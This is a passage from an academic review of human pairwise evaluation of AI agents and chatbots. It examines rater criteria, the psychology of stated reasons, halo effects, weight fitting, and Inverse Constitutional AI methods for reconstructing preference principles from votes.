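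### More human-like, or better?

The wording of the question probably explains part of this contrast. People talk about smoothness when asked which agent is more human and about results when asked which is better. The same quality can count for an agent under one question and against it under the other. The rater who took a bump into a wall as a sign of humanity probably would not have called it good navigation. In the kitchen, agent A's trip to the rubbish bin with the apple is clearly a fault if the question is which agent did better, but it might help if the question is which seemed more human, since absent-minded people carry things to the wrong place.

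But the two studies differ in how well their agents performed. In the navigation test, all the agents had learned to reach the target reliably, so raters had little besides style to write about. In Minecraft, many of the programs failed, and failure is the obvious thing to mention. Separating the effect of the question from the effect of performance would require showing the same videos to two groups of raters and changing only the question. *BEDD* comes fairly close, because every form asked about both human-likeness and overall quality. Milani and colleagues propose using the data to learn which of the specific questions most influence the overall judgement, but do not do so.

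A study of real robots suggests that success matters as much as wording. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared programs that control a robot arm. Each evaluator set up a scene, chose a task, ran two programs in turn without knowing which they were, and gave each a progress score from 0 to 100. The evaluator then said which program they preferred, by whatever standard they liked, and explained why. The preference was consistent with the progress scores in 89% of the 612 comparisons. In the other 11%, it either went against the scores or favoured one program when the scores were equal.

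Atreya and colleagues print seven explanations from comparisons with equal progress scores, and nearly all are about how the program did the task. One program was "sluggish" and another more decisive. One closed a drawer without stopping, while its rival got distracted halfway by some plastic food. Another did the job on the first try. One put an object down beside the bowl it had come from, which the evaluator called more natural. Evaluators therefore gave speed and naturalness as reasons for preferring an agent without being asked about either, though "natural" here refers to where the object ended up and not to how the arm moved. Atreya and colleagues chose the seven explanations to illustrate what progress scores miss, so they don't show how common such reasons are. They are consistent with raters looking first at whether the agent did the job and considering style when that doesn't decide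 between the two.

If this is right, the criteria a study collects will depend on how good its agents are. Raters who compare weak agents will produce a rubric about basic competence, and the rubric will go out of date as the agents improve.

The questions a developer asks can also change which agent wins. In *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026), people rated animated figures that gesture as they speak. They rated three systems and reference motion, which came first on every question. With the sound off, when raters could judge only the motion, SemTalk generally came second and EMAGE third. With the sound on, when they judged how well the gestures fitted the timing and content of the speech, EMAGE moved ahead of SemTalk. This is not a clean test of wording either, because people rated single videos and the sound changed along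 with the questions.

### Criteria that raters volunteer and criteria that researchers supply

In the navigation test, raters got an empty text box and had to think of their own reasons. In *BEDD*, raters first answered six to ten specific questions, then voted on who was better overall, and then wrote a justification. They were told that the specific questions might help them decide. The justifications are free text, but raters wrote them after reading the researchers' criteria.

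The examples show this influence. The rater who complained about the house wrote that the player had failed to use "the appropriate type of block", which is almost the wording of a question on the form. The rater who wrote "like a bot" had just read a question containing the word "bot". Both may have noticed these things unprompted, but we cannot tell from the data. Anyone who codes the justifications in *BEDD* will probably find many of the form's own criteria, but this would not confirm that the form's questions were the right ones.

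Supplied questions may also shorten the justifications. Raters wrote least about the animal pen, which had the most questions, and Milani and colleagues suggest that raters felt less need to explain what they had already ticked. The evidence is slight, because the pen justifications are only about three words shorter than those for the cave and the waterfall, and the pen was also one of the harder tasks.

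The criteria raters volunteer and the criteria they are asked about can't replace each other. Two of the four printed justifications mention idleness, yet none of the forms included a question about whether a player had stopped. Conversely, raters seldom bring up harm to the village when both players are harmless, so a study that relied on volunteered reasons could miss it. The same is presumably true of most safety criteria, which matter a great deal but go unnoticed as long as nothing goes wrong.

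Recent studies vary in how much say they give raters over the criteria. *RoboGesture* (2026), a study of gestures for humanoid robots, had 100 participants each compare 40 pairs of videos on four criteria fixed in advance, including whether the gestures matched the rhythm of the speech and whether they matched its meaning. This method ranks systems efficiently on qualities the researchers already care about, but it cannot reveal other criteria that raters might use.

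Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,749 comparisons of simulated robots from online workers for *RobotArena ∞*. They required a written reason for each choice, mainly to keep raters attentive. They report that this made the votes more accurate but give no figures, and they ranked the robots using only the votes. Requiring reasons may therefore be useful even to researchers who never code them.

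Researchers could collect both kinds of criteria on one form by changing the order, so that raters vote and explain their choice first, then answer the specific questions on a separate page that does not let them go back. The explanations would then be the raters' own, and the questions would still cover whatever they had left out. However, raters who have already chosen a winner may answer the specific questions to match. Giving half the raters one order and half the other would show how much the order affects the explanations and the answers, and would require no more raters than *BEDD* already had.

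## Are the reasons people give the reasons they chose?

Raters who explain a vote before seeing any of the researchers' questions choose their own words, but they can still be wrong about why they voted that way. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people misidentify their own reasons. Several of the experiments they argue over resemble pairwise comparisons of agents because people choose between a few options and then say why.

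### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to say which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewer asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

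People also made the opposite mistake and cited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. In another experiment, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating.

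Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment do not consult a memory of how they made it. They ask themselves what would plausibly lead someone to such a judgment. An experiment by Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, tested this by asking women to read a job application and judge the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee at the interview or was someone the reader expected to meet. Readers then said how much each fact had influenced their judgments. For the applicant's intelligence, their reports correlated at 0.94 with the facts' real effects. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Other people, who had seen only a summary of the facts and guessed at their influence, did about as well on intelligence and about as badly on liking. (Each correlation rests on only five facts,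 so the figures are rough.)

On this account, "it was quicker" may be a rater's theory of what makes a household agent good. Speed is a plausible cause, and presumably a real one in many comparisons, so the theory will often be right. But raters will not mention causes that sound silly, such as which video was on the right, so even careful coding of their explanations will not reveal those causes.

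Critics have found several problems with these experiments. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people examined the stockings from left to right. If they preferred each pair to the previous one unless it seemed worse, they would end up choosing the pair on the far right, because the stockings were identical. Someone who followed this rule and then cited quality would be describing it correctly, since position affected only the order in which they looked. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the data are undermined by demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter expects. For example, an experimenter who apologises for the noise and then asks whether it affected the ratings more or less invites participants to say yes. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged this possibility. They also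 chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not measure how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

### Defending the other option

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested people's explanations of individual choices. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when swaps reported later were included. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

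Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some explanations fit only the wrong photograph, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde woman. Others fit only the original, such as praise for a smile from someone holding a picture of a solemn face, so participants sometimes still gave their real reasons after the swap.

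In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with people who rate AI output. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked raters to explain their choice showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One rater had preferred an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by referring to Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the rater praised it for being specific and accurate.

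The 91% probably overstates how many raters were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater's explanation said outright that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen, and a paid worker may hesitate to contradict the page. In all, 40% of raters showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had not objected to any of the four swaps described the manipulation afterwards. The raters' preferences may also have been weak, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Someone who has watched one agent heat an apple and another drop it would presumably object more often, although Johansson and colleagues found that swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones.

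In choice blindness experiments, people can give convincing reasons for a choice they did not make. These experiments swap the options, which an ordinary rating form does not do, so they don't show that people invent reasons for the choices they did make. Still, the fluency and detail of an explanation are no evidence that it is accurate. Wu's raters also saw only one answer while they wrote their reasons. Keeping both trajectories on screen, with the rater's choice marked, would at least let raters check what they are explaining.

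Judge models have a related weakness. Wu calmly told fifteen language models, since overtaken by newer ones, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine, accepted it in 1.5% of trials, but in 51.7% when its first reply gave a choice without reasoning. It had apparently been checking the claim against its own written explanation.

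### Explaining can change the choice

In the first study in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the rest wrote about why they had chosen their university major. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who wrote about their major correlated at 0.55 with those of trained experts, compared with only 0.11 for students who wrote about the jams. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons settle on whatever is easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and give it too much weight.

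Disagreeing with jam experts isn't necessarily a mistake, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They let 43 students choose a poster to take home, some of them after analysing their reasons. Of those who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took a Monet or a Van Gogh rather than a humorous poster, compared with 64% of those who had. In a phone call about 25 days later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others.

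The MIT Press Reader raises two objections to the jam study. The students' reasons closely matched their own ratings, so they did know why they gave those ratings. Most of them also tasted all five jams before writing anything, which may have blurred their memories. Both objections are fair, but neither removes the concern that asking raters for reasons when they compare agents may change their votes, even if the reasons match those votes.

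Most of the agent studies ask for the explanation after the vote. This protects the first vote, but raters then expect to explain later votes too and may start to favour the agent that is easier to defend. The Minecraft questionnaires carry a different risk, because they asked specific questions before the overall vote, and answering those questions could change it. In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students considered which courses to take, and some of them rated every attribute of every course. Those students' choices moved away from expert opinion, and they distinguished less sharply between the courses.

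### When people do know

The best evidence for stated reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and Morris and colleagues compared these statements with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

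Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. Participants were more accurate than the observers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people know no more about their own choices than an outsider does. However, Morris and colleagues say the result holds for controlled settings. Their study listed the nine attributes for every option, whereas someone watching a video of an agent has to identify the attributes themselves. The study therefore supports asking raters how much each criterion on a list matters to them. It provides less evidence about whether the first reason they write in an empty text box is the main reason for their vote.

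Experts have done worse in some studies. Newell and Shanks cite a study of 13 stockbrokers, whose stated weights correlated at only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their stock selections. They suspect the method of asking is partly to blame, because experts typically state their weights once, after a long series of judgments. When Lagnado and colleagues asked people after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue, the answers correlated strongly with the fitted weights. People may also recognise their own habits better than they can describe them. Ten months after making decisions about 130 hypothetical patients, doctors looked at 12 bar charts of fitted weights and picked the three they thought were closest to their own. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

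Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. The two sides' findings overlap more than their conclusions do. People report their reasons most accurately when the real cause is plausible, when they can see it listed, and when researchers ask promptly. An open question about a long video, asked at the end of a session, meets few of these conditions. In *HAL* (2026), for instance, people compared chatbots for human-likeness and afterwards answered a survey about the criteria they had used. The 55 responses resembled the criteria the researchers already had. This may mean that the criteria were right, or just that researchers and participants share a theory of what sounds human.

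### The halo effect

Asking for a separate vote on each criterion avoids the empty box but introduces the halo effect, the influence of an overall impression on judgments of particular qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the definition to Thorndike in 1920. Nisbett and Wilson demonstrated the effect with two filmed interviews of the same college teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version also said that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made those qualities irritating.

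The halo effect can make a single preference look like several. Suppose that agents A and B are equally tidy, but 70 of 100 raters prefer A because it is faster. Suppose also that, when asked which agent was tidier, half of the raters repeat their overall vote and the other half guess. A will then win the tidiness question by about 60 votes to 40 (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50). If the form has four more questions on which the agents are equal, A will win those by about the same margin. The results will seem to show that A has many modest strengths, although its only advantage is speed.

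Correlated answers also contain less information than their number suggests. If k answers correlate with one another at r, their average is only as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent answers. For five criteria and a correlation of 0.7, this comes to about 1.3.

The halo also undermines an obvious check on a rubric, which is whether votes on the criteria predict the overall vote. Suppose five criteria had nothing to do with the choice, but raters repeated their overall vote on each with probability one half and guessed otherwise. Each answer would match the overall vote 75% of the time, and the majority of the five answers would match it about 90% of the time. That is close to the speech study's 93.0%, although the study predicted the choice of the majority of raters, not each rater's choice.

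Ratings on different criteria may correlate because good agents are good at several things, so correlation doesn't prove a halo effect. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations among people's and language models' judgments of dialogue, with no clear distinction between the categories. It takes this as evidence that models can approximate human judgment. But the correlations would look much the same if people and models each formed one impression of a dialogue and repeated it in every category.

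Answers that disagree with the overall vote are the most informative, because a halo effect biases answers towards agreeing with it. For example, the Minecraft raters favoured GoUp's searching but not its cave-finding.

### Testing a stated reason

One test is whether a rater's stated reasons predict their other votes. A rater might judge 40 pairs, say how much each criterion matters, and then judge 20 more, which researchers try to predict from the stated weights. The test needs new pairs because a reason such as "it was quicker" will always fit the vote it was given for. In the studies by Reilly and Doherty that Newell and Shanks review, weights fitted to earlier judgments predicted new ones better than stated weights did in almost every case. But in a study of flight instructors that used structured interviews, the stated policies predicted better for 12 of 19 participants, so careful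 questioning may help stated weights predict as well as fitted ones. Researchers can also try to predict the rater's votes from another rater's stated weights. If these work equally well, the rater's reasons may reflect common taste rather than self-knowledge, which would matter little to someone who only wants a rubric.

People are unlikely to say they chose a behaviour because of the side it appeared on, but showing the same pair again with the sides swapped tests for this. If A gets 70% of the votes on the right and 50% on the left, position moves its share about ten points either way from 60%. Researchers who always put A on the right would attribute the whole 70% to A's qualities.

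Wu recommends having raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose, to make their preferences more stable. The jam and poster studies suggest that this could also change what they choose. Researchers could test the effect of timing by asking one group for criteria before the vote, another after it and a third not at all. If the first group votes differently from the third, asking for criteria first has changed the raters' preferences. If the first two groups name different criteria, some of the reasons given afterwards are probably justifications.

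None of these tests shows directly that a particular criterion caused a vote. To show that, researchers have to edit a trajectory so that only that criterion changes, which is difficult because one edit can change several things. Deleting agent A's detour to the rubbish bin, for example, would also make A two actions faster and remove the suspicion of dirt, so researchers need several edits to separate these effects. The table illustrates this with invented votes. For each version of A, 100 new raters compare it with the same recording of B.

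| Version of agent A | Actions | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a detour to the bin | 9 | 40 |
| Detour to a clean worktop instead | 9 | 42 |
| No detour, but the same walk in shorter steps | 9 | 60 |
| No detour | 7 | 63 |

Replacing the bin with a worktop removes the dirt but keeps the pointless trip, and gains A two votes. Removing the trip while keeping the number of actions the same gains 18 more, and saving two actions gains another three. A seems to have lost its votes because of the pointless trip. The 95% interval for the trip's effect runs from about 4 to 32 votes, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

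Suppose 15 of the 60 raters who preferred B to the original A wrote that the bin was dirty. If all 15 had chosen B for that reason, the worktop version should have gained about 15 votes, but it gained two. However, the interval for that gain runs from about −12 to 16, so all 15 raters could still be right about why they chose B. Narrowing the interval to five votes in 100 either way would take about 740 raters for each version.

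Removing a fault may not reveal that it mattered, however many raters take part. Someone who disliked both the dirt and the aimlessness would still vote for B after the dirt was removed, although the dirt alone might have been enough to put them off. Researchers should therefore also add the dirt alone to a trajectory that has neither fault, for instance by having A rest the apple on the bin lid while keeping to its route.

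The same recordings can be used to measure the halo effect. The first two versions take the same number of actions, so if raters call the one with the bin slower, their dislike of the bin has affected their judgment of speed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a similar test for language models. The test adds praise or criticism of one attribute and checks whether the rating of an unrelated attribute changes.

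### Criteria that cause votes and criteria that people endorse

If a larger experiment confirmed that dirt hardly affects votes, whether hygiene should be removed from the rubric would depend on whether the rubric is meant to list causal criteria or endorsed ones. A criterion is causal if changing it changes votes, and endorsed if raters think, on reflection, that it should count. Screen position can be causal, but nobody endorses it. Nearly everyone may endorse hygiene even though it has little effect on votes, perhaps because raters watching two agents side by side are busy comparing their speed.

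Newell and Shanks warn that people may confuse how important a cue is for the task with how important it was in their own judgment. Asking "Why did you prefer this agent?" invites this confusion. It would be better to ask people separately what decided their choice this time and what should count when anyone judges such an agent.

Causal criteria are the right ones for predicting which agent people will pick, explaining a ranking, or finding biases in votes before a developer trains on them. A rubric for how an agent should behave needs endorsed criteria. If raters are swayed by a confident manner, a developer who rewards whatever wins votes will get a confident agent, whether or not it completes its tasks.

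Endorsement can also mislead, because people can talk themselves into a preference that they later regret, as happened with the posters. Someone who approves in principle of an agent that looks inside the microwave every time may tire of it after three weeks. Researchers should therefore ask for endorsement after people have lived with the behaviour for a while, and expect some criteria to shift as people grade. They can also tell raters which criteria influenced their votes and ask whether those criteria should have. In the apple example, hygiene would probably stay on a rubric for training the agent, because someone will eat the apple, but it would add little to a formula for predicting votes.

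## Can criteria be recovered from the votes alone?

Researchers can predict votes without knowing the raters' reasons. If the votes depend on a few qualities of the agents, researchers can try to infer those qualities from the votes. They may measure qualities they already know about and calculate how much each one counts. Or they may show a language model the pairs and the votes, have it guess what the raters were looking for, and keep the guesses that predict votes. Either method can in principle reveal criteria that raters would never write down, such as a liking for the video on the right. But different criteria can produce the same votes, which limits what researchers can recover.

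### Fitting weights to measured qualities

If an agent's strength in the Bradley–Terry model is a weighted sum of its measured qualities, the probability that a rater prefers agent A to agent B becomes

P(A preferred) = σ(Σ w·Δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here Δ is A's score minus B's score on one criterion, w is that criterion's weight, and Σ sums wΔ over all criteria. The function σ turns the total into a probability, which is one half when the total is zero.

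Suppose speed has a weight of 1.0 and naturalness a weight of 1.5, and A is one unit faster than B but one unit less natural. The total is 1.0 × 1 + 1.5 × (−1) = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, so A should win about 38 votes in 100. A would have to be 1.5 units faster than B to win half the votes. In practice the weights are unknown, and a computer fits them to the votes. The ratio between two weights is more informative than their size, because careless voting shrinks all the weights together.

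If the faster agent in every pair is also more natural, and leads by the same number of units, d, on both criteria, the total is 1.0d + 1.5d = 2.5d. Weights of 2.5 and 0 give the same total, as do 0 and 2.5, or even 4 and −1.5, which would mean that raters dislike naturalness. Researchers can learn only the sum of the weights, and ten thousand more votes on similar pairs would not help. They will notice the problem when a developer builds an agent that is one unit faster and one unit less natural. The predicted share of votes for it is 38% with the original weights, 92% if only speed counts and 8% if only naturalness does.

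Real qualities seldom move together this perfectly, but a strong correlation still greatly increases the number of votes needed. If the differences in speed and naturalness correlate at r, estimating each weight equally well takes roughly 1 / (1 − r²) times as many votes as it would if they were uncorrelated. That is about five times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and fifty times as many at 0.99. Adding pairs in which a slow agent moves naturally and a fast one does not lowers the correlation, so fewer votes are needed.

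A quality that nobody measured can also distort the weights. If the faster kitchen agents skip checking inside the microwave, and raters dislike that, a model that doesn't include checking will give speed too little weight. Collecting more votes will make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

The ambiguity gets worse as the number of qualities grows. When developers train language models on votes, the "qualities" are often thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from each option. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet, but nothing in the standard model favours one explanation over the other. In the paper's experiments, each option is a list of 4,096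 numbers and each person makes 20 choices, so without some restriction countless sets of weights would fit those choices.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns preferences over measured outcomes and also selects the comparisons to learn from. It tests autonomous systems, such as a firefighting drone, in simulated scenarios. It uses two Gaussian processes, flexible models that estimate an unknown function and how uncertain the estimate is at each point. The first predicts measured outcomes, such as fire damage, from the set-up of a scenario. The second learns from pairwise comparisons to predict how much somebody will like those outcomes. This second model doesn't assume that preference is a weighted sum of the outcomes, so it could learn, for example, that cost matters only above a certain level.

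To choose the next pair of scenarios, the system adds three quantities: the information the pair is expected to give about the outcomes, the information it is expected to give about the preferences, and how well liked the outcomes are likely to be. In the drone test, using only expected liking worked better than using only the two information quantities, and using all three worked best.

Another test was about where to place local power sources on an electricity grid. Each scenario had 40 settings and four outcomes: evenness of voltage, cost, service to under-served areas and resilience. On the larger of two grids, the system found better-liked scenarios than a single Gaussian process that predicted preferences directly from the settings. This makes sense, since four outcomes are much easier to explore than 40 settings.

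However, the votes in these tests came from GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and not from people. For the grid, Parashar and colleagues instructed it to put under-served areas first and cost second and to ignore the rest. They then measured success with a formula of their own that has a weight of 1 for under-served areas and −0.5 for cost. The result shows that the system can work out an instruction from the votes of a model that follows it. People's votes are noisier and come with no instruction to check the answer against. (A smaller exercise did use real data on how people choose to travel.)

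The system also needs a complete list of outcome measures in advance, so a kitchen version could not detect that raters dislike the trip to the bin unless someone had included such trips in the list. Choosing pairs carefully can separate speed from naturalness only if the simulator can produce an agent that is fast but unnatural, or natural but slow.

### Letting a language model guess the criteria

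Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start without a list of qualities. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution. The inverse problem is to start from the votes and find a short list of principles that lets a judge model reproduce them. The method has five steps:

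1. Propose. A language model reads one pair of chat answers and the vote, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair in the training set.
2. Cluster. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. Sample. The program picks one principle at random from each group and drops the rest.
4. Test. A language model applies each remaining principle to every training pair and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant". The program compares the answers with the real votes.
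5. Filter. The program discards principles that mislead more often than they help, or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct minus incorrect answers and keeps the top few.

A judge model then receives the finished list and predicts votes on pairs that were not used to make it. The share it predicts correctly is the reconstruction accuracy.

Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, which has 648 pairs of answers, each with votes from four people. Without a list of criteria, a judge model already agreed with most of these votes, because developers train such models on similar preferences, and adding a list made little difference. For a harder test, the researchers reversed every vote, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. With half of the pairs for training and half for testing, the judge model agreed with 34% of the reversed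 votes without a list and 61% with one. The method therefore recovered some information about the preferences behind the votes. But 34% agreement with the reversed votes implies 66% with the original ones, so the judge model was still less accurate on the reversed votes with a list than on the original votes without one.

Removing the testing and filtering steps hurt performance the most, leaving the judge model no better than chance on reversed votes. A language model that explains a vote is guessing at causes, much like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Checking its guesses against other votes gives them some value as evidence.

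The method can uncover criteria that few raters would admit to. Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles and checked the suspicious ones on more than 13,000 votes. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was relevant to 97% of pairs and matched the vote in 57% of those. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched the vote in 58% of relevant pairs in PRISM, a dataset with raters from many countries, but in only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

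These figures do not show that anyone voted for length. Longer answers tend to be more thorough, and if length and thoroughness rise together, votes cannot separate them, just as they could not separate speed from naturalness. Findeis and colleagues therefore do not claim that their principles caused the votes. They argue, reasonably, that a developer should still worry about a bad principle that fits the data, because a model trained on the same votes may learn it.

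### More general principles, and fewer of them

The method can produce a principle that fits only the pair it was proposed from. When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the original method in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, one of its principles was to select the answer that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They changed the prompt to ask for more general principles, and picked the principle nearest the centre of each group of principles instead of a random one. Their second version first groups pairs whose winning and losing answers differ in a similar way, in content, style or sentiment, then asks for principles that explain three such pairs at once.

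They tested both versions on three kinds of votes. On artificial votes made from known principles, accuracy rose from 92% to 94% and 93% for the two versions, but with 50 test pairs, two percentage points is one pair. On pairs chosen because the two answers had very different ratings, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.8% and 76.2%. On ordinary votes about which answer was less harmful, it barely changed, from 60.65% to 60.55% and 60.75%.

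Henneking and Beger also gave the judge model an irrelevant list, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs. It still scored 56.6% on the ordinary votes. The best recovered list therefore scored only about four points higher than the irrelevant one, and with 500 test pairs the margin of error on each figure is also about four points. Including the ratings of both answers in the prompt that asks for principles was more promising, and raised accuracy on the high-contrast pairs to 76.8%. Researchers who collect votes on agents could get similar information by asking voters how much better the winner was.

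Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a short list that would cover nearly all the preferences behind people's votes. They used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for each vote in 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which gave 4,469 distinct preferences. They then used it to merge similar preferences into 230 categories. The 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons cover more than 89% of the original preferences. The most common are clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

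A list of criteria can cover the suggested reasons much more easily than it can predict votes. This list contains both thoroughness and conciseness, so it can explain a win by either the longer or the shorter answer, but it can't be used to predict which will win. Vodrahalli and colleagues do not report how well the 21 categories predict held-out votes. Instead, they showed 50 people pairs of answers with the winner marked and asked why somebody else had preferred it. People ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. This shows that the reasons seem plausible to outsiders, but not that they are the voters' own. The categories do correspond to something in the answers, since training a model on the comparisons labelled "concise" cut the length of its answers by 60%.

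Other variants change how the language model arrives at its explanations. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), Kim, Yoon and colleagues have GPT-4o choose from a fixed menu of five areas, such as style and tone, with five options in each. This makes the results easy to count, but the model can't identify criteria that aren't on the menu. *Democratic ICAI* (2026) instead has several simulated personas debate each vote, on the view that a single explanation misses much of a complex decision.

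### How well the lists predict new votes

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), Clifford, Amir and colleagues ran the original method with six language models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They also tried a refined version, ICAI+, which drops poor principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using pairs where they succeed and pairs where they fail. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

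| Source | Votes | Accuracy on held-out votes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | AlpacaEval, reversed | 61% | 34% with no list |
| Henneking and Beger | Which answer is less harmful | 60.75% | 60.65% with the original method, 56.60% with an irrelevant list |
| Clifford and colleagues | Average of three chat datasets | 65.5% | 64.5% with the original method |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Not reported | – |

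Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy in the low or middle sixties is modest. The highest achievable accuracy is below 100% because people disagree about chat answers, as Wu's raters often did with the votes already in the dataset. A list of criteria might be close to that limit on some of these datasets and far from it on others, and nobody can tell which without several votes on each pair.

Coverage and accuracy, two simple measures of a single principle, are poor guides to its quality. Clifford and colleagues define coverage as the share of pairs to which a principle applies, and accuracy as the share of those pairs on which it picks the winner. In one run on AlpacaEval, the 30 selected principles had an average accuracy of 88% on the training pairs, but the median principle applied to only 0.4% of them, or about two pairs in 520. On new pairs, average accuracy fell to 59%. The 10% rule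 in the original method would have excluded most of these narrow principles, but Clifford and colleagues selected principles by how much each one improved a majority vote on the training pairs.

### Different lists, same votes

More seriously, the evidence so far suggests that the votes do not single out one list. Clifford and colleagues compare two lists that different language models produced from the same PRISM votes. Many principles in the first list concern feelings and relationships, such as showing that the answer understands the user's worry, while many in the second concern practical matters, such as including cash-flow advice or recommending regular maintenance. On 400 test pairs, the first list scored 65.7% and the second 66.0%, a difference of one pair.

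Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their scores were so close, so the example shows that such ties happen but not how often. The example also fits two explanations. The lists may be rival accounts of the same preferences, or the judge models may have made little use of either list and relied on their own judgement. The second is plausible, since advice on cash flow is irrelevant to most conversations. Running each judge model with an irrelevant list, as Henneking and Beger did, would show how much of the 66% is due to the list.

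Another of their comparisons avoids some of this trouble because it keeps the language model and the pool of candidate principles the same. Picking the individually best principles gave a repetitive list, and picking those that worked best together gave a more varied one. On new votes, a judge model scored 66.4% with the first list and 66.0% with the second, a difference well within the margin of error.

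Two lists of criteria can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. If each is wrong on 34% of pairs and they never err on the same pair, they disagree on 68%. Collecting more votes on similar pairs won't settle which list is better, because each will still be right in about half of the disagreements. Researchers need pairs that differ in only one of the disputed qualities, much like the edited trajectories in the previous section.

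Even a single list of principles can give different results, because it doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose a kitchen rubric favours the faster agent, the more purposeful agent and the agent that shuts doors. Agent A wins on speed, and agent B wins on the other two. A majority vote of the principles picks B. A rule that follows the principle with the best record picks A if that principle is speed. A judge model that reads all three may pick either.

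Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters. With the original method's principles, a judge model and a majority vote agreed on 73.4% of test pairs. If each picks the first and second answer about equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is about 0.47. The judge model was more accurate (64.5% against 60.7% for the vote), presumably because it filled gaps in the list with its own preferences. With the refined principles, agreement rose to 78.4% and accuracy was nearly equal, at 65.5% for the judge model and 64.6% for the vote. This is useful for anyone who wants a rubric that people can check, because they can inspect how a majority vote combines the principles but not how a judge model weighs them.

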